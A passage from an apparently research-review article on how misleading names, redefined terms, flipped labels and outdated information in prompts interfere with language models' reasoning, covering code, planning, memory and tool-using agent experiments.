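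Names that were hard to tell apart lowered scores more than false names did. On the LiveCodeBench programs, all four models scored lowest when the names were long strings of similar-looking characters, and Llama 4 Maverick's score fell from 80.2% to 56.4%. A neutral name therefore has to be distinctive as well as meaningless. "Dorvex" would be a poor choice in a system that also had commands called "dorvax" and "dorvix".

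Part of the advantage of the original names came from memory. The researchers gave the programs new inputs that should have produced new outputs, then counted how often models gave the old output from the published dataset. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with similar-looking strings and twice with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. These are intrusion errors, cued by familiar names that described the code accurately. Renaming code can remove this source of interference, but on the original inputs it also removes the benefit of remembering the right answer.

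Names matter more when a model has to explain what a program is for. With its original names, GPT-4o recognised one ClassEval program as the game Minesweeper. After the researchers removed the meaningful names, it described changes to a grid line by line and did not identify the game. GPT-4o's average score for summaries of whole ClassEval programs fell from 87.3 to 58.7, but its score for LiveCodeBench solutions fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. The replacement names in this experiment were uninformative rather than false, but false names could plausibly mislead a model that depends on names to work out a program's purpose, even when it can follow each line.

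### People, small models and confident errors

A later comparison of people and models found clearer harm from misleading names, at least in two small reasoning models. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested how well seven models could predict the output of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions, a task that 50 computer science students had done in an earlier study. The table shows the percentage correct for all the students together and for the two models that did well enough for a useful comparison.

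| Group | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |

Meaningless names made almost no difference to these two models, while misleading names lowered each model's accuracy by about ten points or more. This supports the first prediction. Most of the DeepSeek model's drop came from JavaScript, where its accuracy fell from 58% with meaningless names to 38% with misleading ones. In Python it fell only from 70% to 65%.

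Misleading names hardly affected the students as a whole, but the effect varied with experience. Among students with intermediate experience, accuracy fell from 43% with meaningless names to 38% with misleading ones. In the most experienced group it rose from 44% to 56%, and none of the models showed a similar improvement. Perhaps experienced programmers notice that a name doesn't fit and read the code more carefully. But the groups were small, and it would be surprising if misleading names made experts more accurate.

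Misleading names might also make models confident in their mistakes. The researchers tested this with nine small models on a separate set of 50 problems. They measured confidence as the average probability a model assigned to the tokens in its answer. They counted a wrong answer as confident if its confidence was at least one standard deviation above the model's average for that condition.

The researchers then looked at how far the misleading names were in meaning from the originals and how much of the model's uncertainty fell on those names. When both were low, 10 of 202 answers (4.95%) were confident and wrong, compared with 8 of 80 (10.00%) when both were high. With so few of these errors, the apparent doubling could be due to chance. Accuracy was 32% when both were low and 21% when both were high.

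The models' confidence in wrong answers was lower with misleading names than with meaningless ones on 26 of the 50 problems and higher on the other 24. So misleading names do not seem to consistently raise or lower small models' confidence when they are wrong. An agent that asks for help only when its confidence is low might therefore not ask about a misleading name.

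## Experiments that redefine words and labels in the prompt

Predicting what a program does under swapped operators requires a model to use new meanings and carry out a long calculation. Other experiments remove most of the calculation by stating a new meaning in one sentence and asking a short question. An agent faces a similar task when it reads "archive deletes permanently" in a manual and then has to use the command. Some of the newest models score almost perfectly on the simplest of these tests. Older and smaller models have done worse when the prompt also contained ordinary uses of the words, or when they had to work out the new meaning from examples.

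### The Redefine task

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One of the eleven winning entries, Redefine, has 1,244 items. A typical item redefines π as 462, and the model must choose whether its first digit is 4 or 3. A model that always ignored the redefinition would score 0%, and one that guessed would score about 50%.

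People had no trouble with a sample of the items, but in every family of models the largest one did worse than the smallest. In more than half of the families, the smallest model scored above 50% and the largest scored 50% or lower. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the usual meanings more firmly and so rely less on the prompt. This fits the prediction that stronger prior meanings interfere more, though they did not measure the strength of those meanings separately from model size. A small model might also pick 4 just because the prompt contains that digit. Most of these models had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions.

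In 2026, Wu and Xiao reran Redefine to test whether models follow a stated meaning, and the results were very different. GPT-6-astra scored 99.8%, missing two or three items, and GPT-5.6-terra scored 95.0%, missing about 62. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 63.0%, which is not far above guessing.

Wu and Xiao also removed the redefinitions, and both OpenAI models then gave the usual meaning about 98% of the time. So these models can set aside meanings they otherwise give reliably, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with swapped operators in short programs. The rerun can't show whether size, training in following instructions or something else made the difference. The items have also been public since 2023, so the newer models may have been trained on some of them.

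### Redefined constants

*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) used harder questions. It tested 19 models on new values for 15 constants and on redefined units, such as a minute of 100 seconds. The new value of π could be fairly close to the real one (4.5), far from it (500) or absurd (−10). In other prompts, π took the value of another constant, such as Planck's constant. Models had to give the first digit of π in the easiest question, multiply π by 3 in the next, and calculate the surface area of the Earth in the hardest.

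An answer counts as anchored if it would have been right before the redefinition. The table shows how many of the 15 hardest questions got an anchored answer when the model wrote its own answer and when it chose from a list.

| Model | Negative value: written | Negative value: chosen | Another constant's value: written | Another constant's value: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
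| Llama 70B | 2 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Llama 405B | 4 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

Among the Llama models, the largest gave the most anchored answers, partly because a model can only fall back on an answer it knows. Without any redefinition, Llama 8B wrote correct answers to 8 of these questions and Llama 405B to 11. That difference is too small to explain why Llama 8B gave 3 anchored written answers and Llama 405B gave 8 when a constant took another's value. The larger Llama models gave even more anchored answers when they were given lists of answers, probably because the lists included the usual answer.

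However, the hardest questions are not entirely fair. The question about the Earth's area does not mention π, and with π set to −10, the "correct" answer is about −1.6 billion square kilometres. A model that gives the real area may be interpreting the question sensibly, since redefining a symbol does not change the Earth's size.

The question about the first digit doesn't have this problem, and its results differ between the two kinds of redefinition. Llama 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 4 and 5 anchored answers out of 15, respectively, when the new value was that of another constant, and none when it was a negative number. This somewhat supports the prediction that swaps among familiar terms cause the most mistakes, but the evidence is limited because only one constant changed its meaning and the model had to remember the value of the other. Worked examples and requests for step-by-step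 reasoning changed how often models anchored but did not solve the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran with its extended reasoning turned off, so it might have done better in normal use.

### Redefined logic operators

Engineers and examiners sometimes give a standard logic symbol a special meaning for one problem. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) call it "semantic override" when a model goes back to the standard meaning anyway. They wrote 30 short questions about logic and circuits, apparently including seven that redefined operators or components, and tested three models on them. Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro each got 85.7% of the redefinition questions right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 71.4%. If there were seven such questions, Gemini made two mistakes and the other models made one each.

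In one question, writing two letters side by side, as in AB, meant "A or B" instead of the usual "A and B". The plus sign kept its usual meaning of "or", and A′ meant "not A". The models had to simplify

AB + A′B.

Under the usual rules, this simplifies to B. Under the new rule, it becomes (A or B) or (not A or B), which is always true. ChatGPT and Gemini answered B, while Claude used the new rule.

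Claude made its mistake on a question about a NAND gate, a circuit component that normally outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. The question defined it as outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1. Claude rejected this definition and used the standard one, while ChatGPT accepted it. Thota and colleagues count both openly rejecting a definition and silently ignoring it as semantic override, though the two mistakes would have different consequences in an agent. If an agent says that the manual's definition of "archive" must be wrong, someone can correct it before it acts, but an agent that silently uses the ordinary meaning gives no warning.

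There were so few questions, and each model answered each one only once, so these percentages can't rank the models. But they show that capable models from late 2025 could still ignore an explicit definition in a one-line problem.

### A definition followed by ordinary usage

In all of these tests, the question comes soon after the definition. A working agent usually reads other text in between, such as emails and records, in which the same words may have their ordinary meanings. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested the effect of a single sentence placed between a definition and a question.

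The researchers used one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and 30 common words, which they paired in both directions to get 870 pairs. For each pair, the prompt told the model to interpret one word as if it were the other, such as "letter" as "mouse". The model then had to continue an unfinished sentence, such as "The cat chased the tiny gray", and the researchers recorded the probability of each of the two words coming next.

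With only the instruction, the model behaved roughly as expected. Averaged over all pairs, the probability of the redefined word ("letter" in this example) rose from 0% to 59%, and the probability of the usual word ("mouse") fell from 18% to 2%.

Without an instruction, adding the sentence "The letter eats crumbs" had little effect. The model did not start calling mice "letters", and if anything, "mouse" became slightly more likely.

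When the sentence came after the instruction, its effect depended on how it used the words. The table shows the results for the instruction to interpret "letter" as "mouse", with example sentences similar to the researchers'.

| Sentence after the instruction | What it does | Effect on the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| The letter eats crumbs. | Follows the instruction | Almost none |
| The postman brought the letter. | Uses the redefined word normally | "Letter" becomes less likely, but "mouse" does not replace it |
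| The mouse eats crumbs. | Uses the usual word for the animal | "Mouse" becomes the more likely word again |
| The postman brought the mouse. | Implies the opposite redefinition | "Mouse" becomes the more likely word again |

The way a language model turns scores into probabilities may explain why a sentence has little effect alone but a large effect after an instruction. Adding a fixed amount to a word's score multiplies its odds against any other word by a fixed factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading "The mouse eats crumbs" multiplies the odds of "mouse" by 60. Without the instruction, "mouse" may already be ahead by 10,000 to 1, so the sentence makes no visible difference. After the instruction, "letter" is ahead by about 30 to 1 (59% against 2%), which is close enough for the same factor of 60 to put "mouse" ahead by 2 to 1.

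The source of the push is less clear. Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the model treats the sentence as further evidence of what the words mean. They also mention a simpler possibility, that the model tends to repeat words it has just read. That would explain three of the four rows in the table, but not why the redefined word became less likely after a sentence that used it normally.

The reversal may not be a mistake. The instruction only changed how to interpret "letter" and didn't rule out "mouse", so "mouse" was still a reasonable way to finish the sentence about the cat. The experiment measured which word the model chose to express a meaning, so it didn't test how the model interpreted a redefined word.

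Agents make this kind of choice whenever they pick a command. Suppose a glossary says that "archive" deletes records and "delete" stores them, and the agent then reads an email saying "we deleted the duplicates last year". If the result carries over, the email could lead the agent to choose "delete" the next time it needs to destroy a record. An email that used "archive" in its ordinary sense would be less harmful, because in the experiment such sentences weakened the new meaning without reversing the choice. So someone checking an agent's documents for risky language should look for ordinary uses of both words.

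Telling a model that the new meaning lasts does not seem to prevent interference from the usual word. In a smaller test with 56 pairs, one version of the instruction said that the redefinition applied for the rest of the conversation, but a sentence with the usual word still raised that word's probability by roughly 30 percentage points and lowered the redefined word's probability by about as much.

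These results come from one fairly small model that had to continue the text immediately, without reasoning first. Many of the word pairs were also strange, because pairing all 30 words with each other meant asking the model to interpret a noun like "truth" as a verb like "run". Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the models that do well on Redefine. Goworek and Dubossarsky cite related work by Camassa and Shiller, who found that repeated examples contradicting an instruction can lead models to follow the examples instead. A model's scores on standard tests of ability were a poor predictor of how easily this happened.

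### Flipped labels

Sometimes a prompt gives examples of a new meaning without stating it. In a flipped-label experiment, the prompt might show film reviews with their labels swapped, so that every positive review is labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive". The model then has to label a new review, and must work out from the examples that the labels are swapped. Researchers call this in-context learning.

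In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples of each label and varied how many were flipped. They scored the answers by the true labels, so a low score meant the model had followed the flipped examples. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with ordinary labels and 22.5% when all of them were flipped. Each task had two labels, so the model followed the flipped ones about 77.5% of the time, somewhat less often than it had followed the ordinary ones. Small models mostly kept giving the true labels or fell to chance.

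Here larger models did better at adopting the new meaning, whereas on Redefine they did worse. Finding a pattern in 32 examples is hard for a small model, while the answer to a Redefine question may be visible in the prompt. A larger model is better at finding such patterns but probably also has stronger associations with the words' usual meanings, and which matters more seems to depend on the task.

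Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with the neutral names "foo" and "bar". Comparing these results with those for flipped labels gives some of the clearest evidence of interference. Google's Flan-PaLM models, which had extra training in following instructions, learned the neutral labels better than the original PaLM models did. But even when every label was flipped, the Flan-PaLM models followed the flipped labels no more often than they would have by guessing, while the best PaLM model followed them 69% of the time.

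*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, even with the largest number of examples tested in the prompt.

Later work looked at small open models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight of them, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on up to eight examples. The paper concludes that such models cannot flip their labels, and reports that they did so exactly 0% of the time. That figure tells us nothing, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can do that. The separate results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are more useful:

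| Task | True label, ordinary examples | True label, flipped examples | Flipped label, flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.7% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 77.6% | 58.9% | 27.0% |
| News topics (AG News) | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% |

On film reviews, the model followed the new labels about half of the time. On news topics, which have four labels, about 35% of its answers were neither the true label nor the flipped one. Interference can therefore cause general confusion as well as a return to the old meaning, as it did in the older experiments on word lists.

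Krishna Kumar argues that getting models of this size to follow reversed labels requires more than examples, such as symbol tuning, which is further training with arbitrary labels. That may be right, but eight examples are too few to establish it. Accuracy on film reviews fell by only 5 to 10 points with one flipped example and by more than 40 with eight, so the model was still changing its answers as examples were added. Wei and colleagues used four times as many examples.

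The difficulty might also depend on how a model is built. Most language models are transformers, which can look back at each earlier part of the prompt. State-space models compress what they have read into a running summary, and hybrids combine the two designs. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) compared seven models of all three kinds, each with around one billion parameters. With up to 32 examples with flipped labels, all seven followed the new labels better than they did with no examples, and models with the transformer's look-back mechanism improved the most.

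The results are compatible with Krishna Kumar's conclusion, although they sound more hopeful. Without examples, a model has no information that the labels are flipped, so its starting score is low and even a shift from the old meaning to guessing would improve it. The results suggest that changing a model's design will not by itself remove interference.

### Being told and being shown

No study here tests the same models with both a definition and examples of the same meaning. Still, there are good reasons to expect a definition to work better, because it identifies which word has changed, whereas a positive review labelled "negative" could be a mistake. A model trained to be helpful might even correct the label. Similarly, an agent that sees a colleague use "archive" to destroy a record may conclude that the colleague made an error, and only a definition would clearly rule that out.

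How well a model follows a statement also depends on what the statement asks it to believe. On Wu and Xiao's questions about an imaginary trading desk and restaurant group, adding the definitions raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 69.9% to 96.6%. Some definitions shared words with the correct answer, which made those questions easier, but accuracy still rose from 61.7% to 91.1% on 180 questions without obvious overlap. The slightly newer V4.1 Flash scored only 63.0% on Redefine. One possible reason is that a restaurant's special term is easier to believe than π being equal to 462. If so, Redefine may underestimate how well such models would follow a company's real glossary.

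GPT-6-astra almost always applies a stated definition correctly when given one definition and one short question, and GPT-5.6-terra is not far behind. Cheaper models like DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which companies may prefer for agents that make thousands of calls, are less reliable. Real documents are also harder than test items. In Wu and Xiao's experiment, giving GPT-5.6-terra the definitions from commercial contracts corrected only about half of its errors, although some of the questions were faulty.

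## Experiments on outdated information within one prompt

An old meaning can come from earlier in the prompt as well as from training. During a long job, an agent might read that "archive" keeps a record for thirty days, later that it keeps one for ninety, and finally that it deletes records immediately. All three statements stay in the prompt, but only the last is still true. Researchers usually study this with simple lists and direct questions, so most of the results below are about models answering questions rather than agents carrying out tasks.

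### A stream of updates

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, turned the word-list experiments into a test for language models called PI-LLM, where PI stands for proactive interference. The model reads a stream of pairs, each giving a category and its new value, and then reports the latest value of every category. A very short stream might look like this:

```
tool: plunger
landform: moraine
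tool: ruler
landform: valley
tool: hammer
landform: dune
```

The right answers are "hammer" and "dune". A model that answers "plunger" or "ruler" has made an intrusion error. The design extends A-B, A-C to A-D and beyond by repeatedly pairing the same cue with new responses.

The real streams had 46 categories with 3 to 400 values each, or up to 18,400 pairs. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of values per category, *n*:

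accuracy ≈ *a* − *b* log<sub>2</sub>(*n*),

where *a* and *b* depend on the model. Each doubling of *n* therefore costs about the same number of percentage points. If *b* were 12 (an invented number), going from 10 to 20 values would cost 12 points, and so would going from 200 to 400. The largest models still did fairly well with 400 values, but all except one of the medium-sized models scored zero. People's recall, according to earlier studies that Wang and Sun cite, levels off after a certain amount of interference.

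With few updates, models' wrong answers were mostly values from just before the final one. With more updates, the wrong answers came from earlier updates, and with the most updates, models often gave values that had never appeared.

Longer streams could be harder to read simply because they contain more text. Wang and Sun therefore kept the text the same length and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right with two categories and less than 5% right with 46. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the errors, but this test varied the amount of work rather than the number of old values.

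Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, used a better control. They assigned several values in turn to one variable and padded the prompt with unrelated lines. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect on prompts of the same length with no overwritten values, but got worse as the number of overwritten values grew. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were overwritten values of the right variable.

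### Telling the model to ignore old values

Wang and Sun also inserted an instruction, after most of the old values, to forget all earlier values of a category. With 100 values per category, this raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and it lowered accuracy for GPT-4.1-mini. Errors then clustered on the values just before the instruction, so the instruction may have made those values more prominent instead of suppressing them.

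In another version, models first had to predict where in the stream the answer would be. They correctly predicted that it would be at the end, but their accuracy did not improve. This resembles the results with swapped code symbols, where models could identify a rule and still fail to apply it.

The researchers got better results by inserting a faked exchange partway through the stream, with a question about the current values and a made-up answer, as though one task had ended and another was starting. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did about as well with 150 values per category as it had with 30 to 45 without the exchange. However, this method reduces the influence of everything earlier in the prompt, including instructions an agent may still need.

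All of these models date from May 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones handle simple updates much better. When Guo and colleagues gave a variable 256 old values and let models reason briefly, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly.

### Is the first value or the latest one harder to recall?

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models streams like those in PI-LLM and asked for either the latest or the first value of each category. Errors on the latest value reflect proactive interference, and errors on the first reflect retroactive interference.

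With three values per category, models averaged about 94% accuracy whether asked for the first value or the latest. With 300, they averaged 25% on the first value and 3% on the latest. Chattaraj and Raj summarised each model's results as the area under its accuracy curve, with a maximum of about 188. All 39 models scored higher on the first value, by 69.5 points on average, which was about 1.7 times the standard deviation of the gaps (*d* = 1.73). People usually show the opposite pattern in paired-associate experiments, where new learning disrupts old learning more than old disrupts new.

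Chattaraj and Raj's explanation is based on attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight a language model gives each earlier piece of text when it processes a new one. Each piece of text can affect only how the model processes later text, so early values might build up more influence than recent ones.

Their own data give this explanation only limited support. If early values had a lasting advantage, wrong answers about the latest value should come mainly from the start of the stream. This happened with three values per category, but only two of those are old values. As the number of values grew, the average position of the wrong answers moved towards the middle of the stream, as it would if models picked old values at random. Guo and colleagues found a preference for recent old values. When a variable had eight old values, 44% of Qwen2.5-7B's old-value errors gave the most recent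 of them, compared with 12.5% expected if it chose evenly. None of the models in that comparison ever returned the first value.

The gap also varied too much between models to be explained by how transformers work alone. OpenAI's o1 and Claude Opus 4.5 are both transformers, but o1 scored 186.4 on first values and 22.0 on latest values, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 and 170.3.

Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. The first values appear to have come in one block of 46 pairs at the start of the stream, where a model could find them all together. The latest values were scattered, and the model had to check that no later value followed each one. The two questions may therefore have differed in difficulty as well as in the direction of interference. Chattaraj and Raj acknowledge that they did not examine attention directly and proposed their explanation only after seeing the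 results.

When the model failed to give the latest value, it gave an old value of the right category in 56% of cases and no value at all in 42.5%, so not all of these errors were intrusions. Only 0.2% were invented values, which conflicts with Wang and Sun's report that such values became common at high loads.

If the direction of this result carries over to agents, an agent asked about a rule that has changed many times will recall the original version more reliably than the current one. It will also rarely signal that it might be wrong, since more than 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty.

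### The current value is still there

When a model returns an old value, it may no longer represent the current one, or it may still represent it but select another. To find out which, Guo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to pick the current value from 21 candidates. On prompts where the models answered with an old value, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave it 3% to 6%. The models therefore usually still represented the current value but failed to select it.

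Guo and colleagues trace the wrong selection to attention. They measured the share that went to old values:

old-value share = *A*<sub>old</sub> / (*A*<sub>old</sub> + *A*<sub>current</sub>),

where *A* is the total attention to each kind of value as the model answers. In Qwen, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher on wrong answers than on right ones. In Llama, the difference was only 1.2 points and could have been due to chance. But shifting attention towards the current value corrected 395 of Llama's 467 old-value errors, which is better evidence that attention affects the answer. The software had to work out the current value first, so this is a test of the cause rather than a ready solution.

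Their simplified mathematical model has the same form as the ratio rule for response competition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current value has a weight of 8 and each old value a weight of 1. The model selects the current value with probability 8/9, or 89%, against one old value, but only 8/72, or 11%, against 64. Although each old value is weak, together they outweigh the current one, as cue overload would predict. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of old values, this probability forms an S-shaped curve with a nearly straight middle, which could explain why accuracy in PI-LLM fell in an almost straight line.

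A reminder of an old value can also cause errors. In one test, the prompt included a sentence that clearly described an old preference as out of date. Moving this sentence closer to the question raised the share of Qwen's answers that used the old value from 14.8% to 36.7%, though GPT-4o made no such errors in either position. An email saying "we used to archive these for ninety days" might therefore be riskier if an agent reads it just before acting than at the start of its job.

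Stronger models fail when the updates depend on one another. Guo and colleagues wrote warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, then asked what was in a slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although 9 of Opus's responses hit the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given the final state. These errors are weaker evidence of interference, because a single mistake in a long chain of moves can also lead to a wrong answer.

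Removing the old text only partly solves the problem, because it requires a way to choose what to keep. *Supersede* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 92% on questions about facts that had changed during a conversation when its prompt contained the full conversation, and 77% when it relied on limited notes that it maintained itself. *Learning to Forget* (2026) instead uses an architecture built to forget overwritten values.

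### Models stored at lower precision

Companies often compress open models to save memory. Quantization does this by storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, which rounds it more coarsely. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026), in *Compress and Forget*, tested whether quantization makes interference worse. In each prompt, they repeatedly changed a person's mood, occupation, favourite colour or favourite animal, then asked for the latest value. The table shows how many values they used in their main comparison for each of three small models.

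| Model | Number of values | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 81.0% | 80.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 16 | 44.0% | 42.2% | 37.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8 | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.0% |

All three models did significantly worse at 4 bits, and Mistral and Phi also did significantly worse at 8 bits. Most of this decline doesn't show in the average over all tests, where Qwen fell only from 97.6% to 96.5% and Phi improved.

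When the values were numbers, such as temperatures or stock prices, the pattern reversed, and the 4-bit models did slightly better relative to the 16-bit ones as updates accumulated. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati suggest that coarser weights blur the differences between words with similar meanings. As evidence, they report that answers with an old value rose from 21.5% of all trials at 16 bits to 24.6% at 4 bits. But almost every error at both precisions was an old value, so this rise is just another measure of the fall in accuracy. The contrast with numbers supports their explanation better, though they did not examine the models' internal states.

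A compressed model therefore needs its own interference test. The study covers only one quantization method and models with up to about 7 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about larger models.

### Memories that affect unrelated tools

Old text can interfere even when it isn't an earlier version of the same rule. Many agents store facts about their users and add them to later prompts. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these memories change how an agent sets a tool's options. In one example, a memory that the user skims novels led an agent to choose "quick" instead of "comprehensive" checks before merging a large product catalogue.

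The researchers wrote 105 such work tasks and ran each one without memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that showed a personal trait, such as impatience or thrift. They then counted how many important settings were worse than in the run without memories. Across eight models, neutral memories worsened 5% to 12% of these settings and trait memories worsened 38% to 83%. Each test involved one real tool call, so these tests are closer than the list experiments to measuring an agent.

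A memory about flying economy can push an agent towards an "economy" setting in an unrelated tool. When Dabas and colleagues swapped in memories that shared no words with the task, the effect was still 85% as large in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% as large in GPT-5.4. Shared words therefore strengthen the interference, but a shared theme is enough to cause it.

To see whether existing tools were vulnerable, the researchers scanned the published descriptions of 6,062 tools and flagged 608 with settings that a personal trait might influence. Using GPT-5.2 and copies of the descriptions, they then tried to cause errors in 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools. They succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one error, a GitHub tool's action changed from "update" to "delete".

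The researchers revised each scenario up to four times to make the effect as large as possible, so these figures show which tools can go wrong but not how often they do. As in PI-LLM, an instruction to ignore irrelevant text helped only partly. It reduced GPT-5.4's rate of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories.

### Testing both sources together

None of these experiments measures how strongly the trained meaning of a word like "archive" interferes with a new one. In PI-LLM, training gives a model no particular reason to prefer "plunger" to "hammer" as the current tool. The competing association comes from old lines in the prompt and disappears if someone deletes them. A model could track hundreds of updates perfectly and still give "archive" its trained meaning, or the reverse.

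Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, studied the opposite case, in which the competition comes only from training. One prompt defined "doctor" as "forest" and asked for a word related to "doctor". A control prompt gave the same definition to "class", a word with no strong link to either answer. Wang compared the probabilities of "forest" and the misleading answer "hospital":

*S* = ln P(forest) − ln P(hospital).

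In Gemma-2-2B, *S* was 16.8 for "class" and 8.0 for "doctor". Using "doctor" instead of "class" therefore reduced the odds in favour of "forest" from about 19 million to one to about 3,000 to one. The model still preferred the right answer, so counting only errors would have missed the interference. All 11 models showed the effect on average. It was larger when a model normally preferred the misleading answer more strongly, except when words were redefined as their opposites. This supports the prediction that stronger prior meanings interfere more, but the prompts contained no outdated definitions.

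Researchers could test interference from ordinary meanings and from superseded definitions together by comparing errors on the familiar word "archive" and the invented word "dorvex", each with and without superseded definitions in the prompt. If the old definitions widened the gap in errors between the two words, the two sources of interference would be reinforcing each other. Researchers would also need to vary whether the superseded definition agreed with the word's ordinary meaning. No published study appears to have run this experiment.

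*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites findings that when passages in a prompt disagree, models prefer the one that matches what they learned in training. That suggests a model will find an outdated rule harder to ignore if the rule fits the usual meaning of its words. But this evidence is indirect, because the passages concerned facts rather than rules, and neither was a later version of the other.

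*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) included both sources in an experiment on acting agents. The meaning of a number in a tool changed without notice, for example whether January was month 1 or month 0, and the documentation did not explain it. Agents new to the tool followed their trained assumptions and succeeded 63% of the time, while agents that had used the previous version earlier in the conversation succeeded only 23% of the time. The latter group's first attempt always used the outdated meaning, even when the new one matched the usual convention. In this case, information in the prompt overrode what the models had learned in training. However, the earlier request had stated the old meaning outright, and the researchers did not analyse whether outdated experience did more harm when it agreed with the trained assumption.

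## Experiments on agents that plan, play and use tools

An agent has to know what its commands do before it can combine them into a plan. Researchers test this with planning puzzles, games and requests that require a particular tool. In most of these experiments, the model writes a whole plan or a single tool call and other software checks it, which is less than a real agent does. The main exception is a simulated household, where the agent picks each action after the previous one has taken effect.

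### Blocksworld and its renamed versions

Blocksworld is a classic planning puzzle. Blocks sit on a table or on each other, a hand can hold one block at a time, and the goal is to reach a particular arrangement. To put block A on block B, the hand picks up A and stacks it on B.

Researchers usually write such puzzles in PDDL, a formal language for specifying what must be true before each action and what the action changes. For example, the "pick-up" action requires an empty hand and a block on the table with nothing on top of it, and afterwards the hand holds the block. A program can therefore check a plan exactly, one action at a time.

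Renaming the action "pick-up" to "melt" or "xk41" throughout a planning problem doesn't change which plans solve it. But "melt" is a misleading name, while "xk41" is neutral. Testing a model with neutral names shows only what it loses without a helpful word, not whether a misleading name would be worse.

Researchers use the name "Mystery Blocksworld" for both kinds of renaming. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a version with deceptive names, although it also describes the dataset's names as "non-specific". *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) uses the name for a version with uninformative symbols.

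Early scores on the renamed puzzles were very low. For problems with three to five blocks, Bohnet and colleagues cite earlier results, apparently from GPT-4, of 40% on ordinary Blocksworld and 4% on Mystery Blocksworld. In their own tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 49.8% and 22.3%. The new names may have lowered scores both by misleading the models and by removing helpful names, and only a version of the same problems with random names could separate the two effects. Bohnet and colleagues tested such a version and call the results "impressive", but give no figures.

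### Random names and newer models

Newer models do far better on much harder problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight planning domains, including Blocksworld, package delivery and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Some Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. The models received the full formal rules and could not use other software. In a second version of the problems, random strings replaced the names of all actions, properties and objects.

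| Model | Solved with standard names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | None possible |

The best conventional planning program solved 234 problems with either set of names. GPT-3.5 solved none in either version, so its results can't show whether the names had an effect. GPT-4.1 got worse, but its initial score was too low to compare the size of its loss with the others.

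Helpful names evidently make less difference to the performance of the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it reasoned at much greater length without them. Its success doesn't seem to depend on recognising puzzles from their structure alone, although it often did so, for example identifying Sokoban when every word had changed. Without helpful names, it solved 7 fewer problems both in the four domains it recognised (97 instead of 104) and in the four it never recognised (134 instead of 141).

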